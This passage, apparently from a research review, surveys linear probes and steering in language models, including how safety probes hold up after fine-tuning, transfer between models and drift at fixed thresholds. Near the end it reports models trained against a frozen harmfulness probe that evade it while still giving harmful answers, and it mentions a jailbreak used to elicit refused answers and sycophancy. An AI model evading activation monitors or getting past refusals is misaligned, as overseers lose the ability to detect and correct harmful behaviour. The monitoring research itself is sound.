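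Probing worked best, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, when λ roughly equalled the average within-class variance per dimension. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times as large. In a sweep over ten layers, steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

For truthfulness, a push along a near-optimal probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of a push along the mean difference. Most of that shortfall would be expected if only a push's component along the mean difference changes behaviour. The probe direction had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed a push along it to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference.

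For sentiment, a direction between the two beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. But the probe had read the first 120 words of each review, while steering started from only the first 24 words and an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering in all six cases. These results apply to directions computed from this formula, and a trained logistic probe may have a different direction.

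### Carrying directions to another model

Probes and pushes also need different maps to transfer between models. Suppose a linear map M, plus a constant, predicts model A's activations from model B's. Then w·h_A is approximately (Mᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so A's probe w becomes Mᵀw in model B. A push is a displacement in A's activation space, so transferring it to B requires a map fitted in the other direction, from A to B. Sadeghi and Becker fitted both maps on neutral text.

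Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. But nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set beforehand. AUROC also can't rise above 1, which makes losses near the top of the scale look small. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79%, a larger share than the mean differences kept in nine of the 12 comparisons. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, so part of the lost steering effect may come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models.

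### Probes limited to effective directions

Another approach is to find the directions that affect the output and train the probe only on those. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did this for 50 concepts in four models. For an activation h, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each token's score for a small change in h, and let p be the vector of next-token probabilities. They define

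G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

A small push of size α along a unit vector v then changes the output distribution by about (α²/2) vᵀGv, measured as a KL divergence. Most directions have almost no effect. In the four models, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total.

They averaged G over many contexts, kept the 128 most effective directions, and trained linear probes using only those. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with the probes' directions improved, by 17% in Llama and up to 118% in Gemma. The ordinary probes evidently gained a little accuracy from directions that hardly affect the rest of the model. The restricted probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which is much easier to compute.

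The effect of a push also depends on the context. In the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva pushed along a direction for green at different tokens. The output was most sensitive to pushes at the last token, but the same push at the earlier word "green" raised the probability of answering "green" by an estimated 3.2 times as much, because the push was better aligned there with the change that promotes that answer. In some contexts, pushing along a concept's direction made the concept less likely. A steering test may therefore fail only because the researcher pushed at the wrong place.

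### When steering works and when it fails

OthelloGPT, which predicts moves in the board game Othello, is the classic example of a model that uses what a probe reads. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to read the state of the board, then edited the activations until the probes showed a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have reached it. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues got similar results with linear probes by labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent. Adding a probe's direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board. These edits are much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy that the model uses the board state, because they changed its predictions in specific ways that follow from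 the rules of the game.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which steering failed on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question that it gets right in at least 60% of repeated attempts. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. Another probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

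Liu tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, whereas Sahoo and colleagues used 15 questions when they tried to steer kinds of reasoning. None of Liu's configurations reliably improved accuracy. Steering tailored to each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering along a general direction from incorrect to correct answers lowered it by 12.1 points. Deleting the direction for these errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions, in ten separate tests, raised it by an average of 0.3 points.

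The pushes changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three configurations that Liu examined more closely, so they were strong enough to matter. A refusal direction also steered the model as expected, so the code worked. Liu suggests that the probe's direction overlaps with information needed for correct reasoning, or is itself necessary for it. Another possible explanation is that the first probe's signal partly records a mistake the model has already made, which changing the signal wouldn't undo. At the end of the question, before the model had started to reason, this probe was only 54.4% accurate, compared with 50% for chance, so its signal arises mostly during the answer.

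Other failures are harder to interpret. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished money already won or lost from gains and losses still open. They tested whether this distinction affects how much the model bets, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing the model's activations either way along this direction raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was zero.

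If the direction controlled betting, opposite pushes along it should have had opposite effects. But such pushes barely changed the model's answer to a direct question about whether the money was settled. The model answered that it was for 14.0% of prompts without steering, 19.8% with a strong push towards "settled" and 12.0% with a strong push the other way. Steering with so little effect can't show whether the model uses the distinction when it bets.

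### Dormant pathways

A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2024) that intervening on a subspace can change the output as if a feature had changed, but do so through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose the activation is h = (y, 0), where y is the label, either −1 or 1. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and would respond to the second, but the second is always 0 on real inputs. The direction (1, 1) is a perfect probe because its score is y. Now take an example with y = −1 and replace its component along (1, 1) with that of an example with y = 1. This adds (1, 1) to the activation (−1, 0) and produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes as though the model had been using y.

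Pushing along each coordinate separately would expose the problem. The first coordinate varies with the property, but pushing along it has no effect. The effect comes from pushing along the second, which never varies across real inputs. More generally, it helps to compare edited activations with those from real inputs, since an edit that creates activations real inputs never produce may have effects that never occur in normal use.

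### Controls for erasure and steering

| Control | The problem it detects |
|---|---|
| Refit the probe on edited activations from new data | The property is still there |
| Delete equally many random directions, or add a random push of equal size | Any edit of that size would do the same |
| Use random directions with the same variance as the probe's | Deleting any highly variable direction does harm |
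| Compare pushes at an equal side effect on unrelated text | One direction works better only because it disrupts the model more |
| Try several strengths and both signs | The push is too weak, or so strong that it breaks the model |
| Steer something already known to respond | The code or the chosen layer is at fault |

In Jiang's tests, deleting random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004, so variance didn't explain the damage from deleting the probe's direction. For parity in the pretrained Mamba, by contrast, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but that doesn't show whether the model uses parity, because there was almost nothing along that direction to delete. A probe can end up with such a low-variance direction when researchers rescale every coordinate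 to the same variance before training. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides each one by its coordinate's standard deviation, which inflates the weights on coordinates that hardly vary.

Researchers can also easily probe one set of activations and edit another by mistake. A Mamba block returns its own output and the incoming residual stream separately, so saving only the stream gives activations from one block too early. In Jiang's models, these differed from the correct ones by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. Some software returns a transformer's last-layer activations after a final rescaling step, but an edit to that layer is applied before the step. Neither mistake causes an error message, and both affect the last layers, where probes often do well.

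## Does the probe still work after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and changes the activations that a probe reads. After fine-tuning a model or replacing it with a later version, a team can use the same labelled prompts to score the frozen probe, score a refitted probe, and compute the angle θ between the old and new mean-difference directions. The two scores show whether the old probe still works and how much refitting would improve accuracy. The angle is easy to misread, because the direction may rotate a lot without making the old probe less accurate.

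### Why a rotation of 30° can be harmless

As with a probe moved to another layer, only changes in the activations along w affect the frozen probe. When scores are roughly normal, its AUROC depends only on the separation, which is the distance between the class averages along w divided by the standard deviation within a class.

Suppose each class is a round cloud with the same spread in every direction, and the old probe points along the old class difference. If fine-tuning turns that difference by θ and changes nothing else, then

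frozen separation = cos θ × refitted separation

A 30° turn gives a factor of 0.87, which lowers an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.89. But fine-tuning can also turn the difference by adding another vector to it, and it can change the spread. In the table, the old probe is w = (1, 0), and the direction has turned by 30° in every row except the first.

| Change | Class difference | Spread in each coordinate | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
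|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Pure rotation | (1.73, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| New information in the second coordinate | (2, 1.15) | 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| The same, with more spread along w | (2, 1.15) | 2, 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

In the third row, the frozen probe does as well as before because the old difference is still there, but a refitted probe would do better. In the last row, the added spread, rather than the rotation, makes the probe lose more than a third of its advantage over chance.

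Comparing average scores requires more care than comparing AUROC, because refitting the probe can itself change the average. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separates this effect from that of fine-tuning by using both the original and refitted truth probes to score the original model and versions fine-tuned to play personas. Switching from the original probe to the refitted ones lowered the average score by 0.40, although their cosine similarity with the original was about 0.97. Switching from the original model to the fine-tuned ones lowered the score by 0.32.

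### Four base models and eight successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models fine-tuned from its base. One was the original developer's chat model, made by instruction tuning. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model. The table gives the AUROC on kinds of XSTest prompts left out of the probes' training.

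| Base model | Base | Distilled, frozen / refitted | Angle | Chat, frozen / refitted | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

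The directions turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts and its toxic prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

These figures compare the frozen probe with its own score on the base model. The classes were somewhat easier to separate in the successors, so the refitted probe beat the frozen one in all eight cases on XSTest, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, refitting would have raised the score by about 0.06 for the chat versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, but lowered it by about 0.03 for the chat version of Qwen Math. A team that keeps the old probe may therefore get slightly lower accuracy than it would by refitting, even when the old probe's score hasn't fallen.

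The angle predicted these changes poorly. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the refitted probes' separation, whereas cos θ predicts 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe doesn't read. But the chat models showed no consistent difference from the prediction, and Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it comes from four models.

To test whether the harmfulness direction had turned unusually far, he built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. He made 35 of them by splitting the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three used labels for whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Under distillation, the harmfulness direction turned slightly more than all 35 group directions in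 three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The length direction turned more than the harmfulness direction in every family. A rotation of about 30° therefore seems ordinary for distillation rather than specific to harmfulness.

The data don't rule out a moderate loss. Tsatsos's 95% intervals for the change on the distilled models reach down to −0.045 for Qwen Math and −0.034 for Llama. He calls these intervals nominal because they treat the eight test groups as independent. Any two of the probes share six of their seven training groups, so the true uncertainty is larger. The agreement across four families and a second dataset is better evidence of stability than any one interval.

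Tsatsos also tested the frozen probe on models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But these models' activations were almost the same as the base model's, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, so the result doesn't show whether a probe would still work after a larger change.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found larger effects in a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. Their probes read which task the prompt had assigned to a given person or thing. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the course of training, and that of probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore remained after refitting, which suggests that the information had also become harder to recover linearly. (A separate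 test of refitted probes during the same kind of training found no trend, so that half is less certain.)

### Answers that chat models refuse to give

Earlier work on instruction tuning gave more mixed results. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked base models for numbers that chat models usually refuse to provide, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They trained linear probes to predict the base model's answers, whether or not they were true, from its activations on the neutral text "This document describes" followed by the occupation, country or name. They then applied the probes unchanged to the chat version and compared the predictions with the answers it gave when a jailbreak prompt overcame its refusal.

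For many questions about countries and occupations, the frozen probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They often did worse for political figures and invented names, but in many of those cases the probes trained on the chat model also did badly. Without the refitted score, one might have wrongly concluded that the frozen probes failed in those cases because instruction tuning had moved the direction, rather than because the direction was hard to find in the first place.

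This test is harder than Tsatsos's in one respect. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, but the chat model may give a different number from the base model. A frozen probe could then fail because the model's answer had changed, even if the direction was still the same.

### Where frozen probes fail

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found failures much more often than Tsatsos did. He trained four kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B chat models, at six layers each, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

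| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

The results varied widely with the property being probed. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 21% for high-stakes situations. Only 8% of the probes that Duan trained to separate XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts lost that much. Tsatsos used the same task, so may have picked an unusually stable case.

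The choice of layer may also explain some of the disagreement, since Tsatsos used the layer where the probe worked best and Duan weighted six fixed layers equally. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 public model updates. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 at the layers they had selected before the update, but fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers.

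In most cases where Duan's probes failed, the information was still present but had moved. Refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases he checked. He also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but his criterion was lenient, as a probe only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or exceed 0.70.

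Such a map has to do more than rotate the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also used a map fitted without labels to restore frozen probes, and it worked in all nine cases tested. When the map could only rotate the activations, it undid about half of the drift. Undoing the rest required stretching or shrinking some directions.

### The threshold may fail first

A probe can become unusable at its old threshold even if it still ranks prompts as well as before. Shire and Kim set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through each update. When they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with its chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. If the scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed and their spread stays the same, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in their mean would produce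 this increase.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that started from a base model. In nine other comparisons, mostly between versions of chat models, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. In that last case, an update of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, even though AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

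A common shift in scores explained only some of these changes. In the comparisons starting from base models, Shire and Kim examined every layer where the false-alarm rate had clearly changed. The shift in average score predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of these cases. Including the change in the spread of scores raised this to 86%.

A team that has kept a set of harmless prompts can easily repair the probe by scoring them on the new model and choosing the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons starting from a base model, this brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target on average. The repaired probe may still detect fewer harmful prompts than it did before the update. For Mistral, it detected 35% on one dataset, down from 40%.

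*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a less complete recovery after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a text-only classifier. At the old threshold, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) was only 0.60. Choosing a new threshold from harmless prompts raised this to 0.71.

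### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

A base model and its successors share most of their training, but researchers have also moved probes between models that different companies trained separately. Entry 100 of one model's activation has no connection to entry 100 of the other's, and the activations may have different lengths, so moving a probe requires a map between the two activation spaces.

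Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fitted such maps for all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, subtracted each model's average activation, and found the rotation R that brought the first model's activations as close as possible to the second's. A probe with direction w in the first model then gets the direction Rw in the second. (When the activations have different lengths, R is the nearest equivalent of a rotation.)

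Mean-difference probes transferred well. On XSTest, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the target model. The figures were 0.78 and 0.79 on a set of maths problems, and 0.82 and 0.87 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether statements are true. Sadeghi and Becker used a more flexible linear map, and their transferred probes also kept most of their accuracy. In Alpman and Altun's tests, however, maps that fitted the unlabelled sentences more closely transferred probes less well, because these maps shrank some directions much more than others.

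After transfer, logistic regression scored 0.91 on XSTest, lower than the mean difference. Logistic regression can gain accuracy on its own model by using directions along which activations vary little, and a map fitted on ordinary sentences may distort those directions. The probe that works best on one model therefore does not always transfer best to another.

Transfer was weaker when the label depended on the target model's behaviour. For sycophancy, Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt positive if the target model changed its answer to match the user's opinion. The mean-difference probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and the logistic probe's from 0.82 to 0.62. Part of this loss occurred because the models were often sycophantic on different prompts, not because of the map.

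Transferring a probe can bring little practical gain when labels are available. On XSTest, a new probe trained on four or fewer labelled prompts in the target model did as well as a transferred one. Matching the transferred probe took 21 labelled prompts on TruthfulQA and 57 on the maths problems. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining where possible, and see transfer as a solution when the original labelled texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

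They matched layers by relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to choose the layers. Across 42 pairs of models, the network reconstructed each target layer best from several neighbouring source layers rather than a single one. A hallucination probe also transferred between models better with the resulting maps than with fixed layer pairings.

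### Shortcuts can be stable too

When a frozen probe keeps its AUROC on a new version of the model, a team has good reason to reuse the probe, at least on the kinds of data they have tested. The result also suggests that the two versions represent whatever the probe reads in a similar way. It doesn't show that the probe reads the right property. For example, in the set of 1,000 prompts where most tests were multiple-choice questions, a probe that detected only the multiple-choice format would keep its AUROC after any fine-tuning that didn't change how the model represents that format.

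Tsatsos's probes had a weakness that carried over to the distilled models. There, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. His comparison with text-only classifiers had already shown that the probes use more than word counts. Transfer doesn't add to that evidence, even when the new model is unrelated, because all of these models learned from human text and need to represent many of the same surface features.

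### Training a model against its probe

Ordinary fine-tuning moves a probe's direction by accident, but a developer can also train the model on the probe's score. The score is then weaker independent evidence that the training worked, because training can lower it without changing the model's behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. At each step, the model generated answers, a probe scored the model's activations on them, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. A second term in the objective kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original model. The researchers compared a frozen probe, one they kept updating from its current weights, and one they retrained from scratch after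 every step. After training, they fitted a new linear probe to each model's activations to see whether it could still detect harmfulness.

| Probe used in training | Harmful answers afterwards | Fresh probe's AUROC, Mistral | Fresh probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Still common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated | Much rarer | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | Much rarer | 0.88 | 0.90 |

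When the probe was frozen, training reduced the penalty for high probe scores to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still averaged above 0.40 on a standard scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had both moved towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary, so the probe stopped flagging harmful text, although the two classes remained separable. If both moved by the same amount, the frozen probe's AUROC would not have changed, and a new threshold would have allowed it to detect harmful text again.

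A model can't keep evading an updated probe with the same shift in activations, because the probe's boundary moves with them. The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, far more than the directions in Tsatsos's successors. But the models rarely learned to refuse. In many answers they reinterpreted the request, for example by giving a recipe for a "bomb dish" when asked how to make a bomb. Other answers were disrupted text.

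*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes the fresh probes' scores as evidence that this kind of training doesn't have to make a model harder to monitor. This evidence is limited because the scores come from labelled answers in an existing dataset, not the trained model's own answers. A model might represent harmfulness clearly when it reads such text but still be hard to monitor when it writes. In one of the harmless recipes, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers interpret this as a remaining trace of the harmful concept, but a probe that responds to alarming words would also score "bomb" highly.

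They also trained Qwen3 14B against probes for dishonesty. Training with an updated linear probe raised its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, from 0.47 to 0.63. Fresh probes still separated honest from dishonest answers in the data used to train them, with an AUROC of 0.98, down from 0.99 before training. On MASK, the AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.72 afterwards. Training hardly weakened the probe there, but the probe was already unreliable at detecting lies told under pressure.
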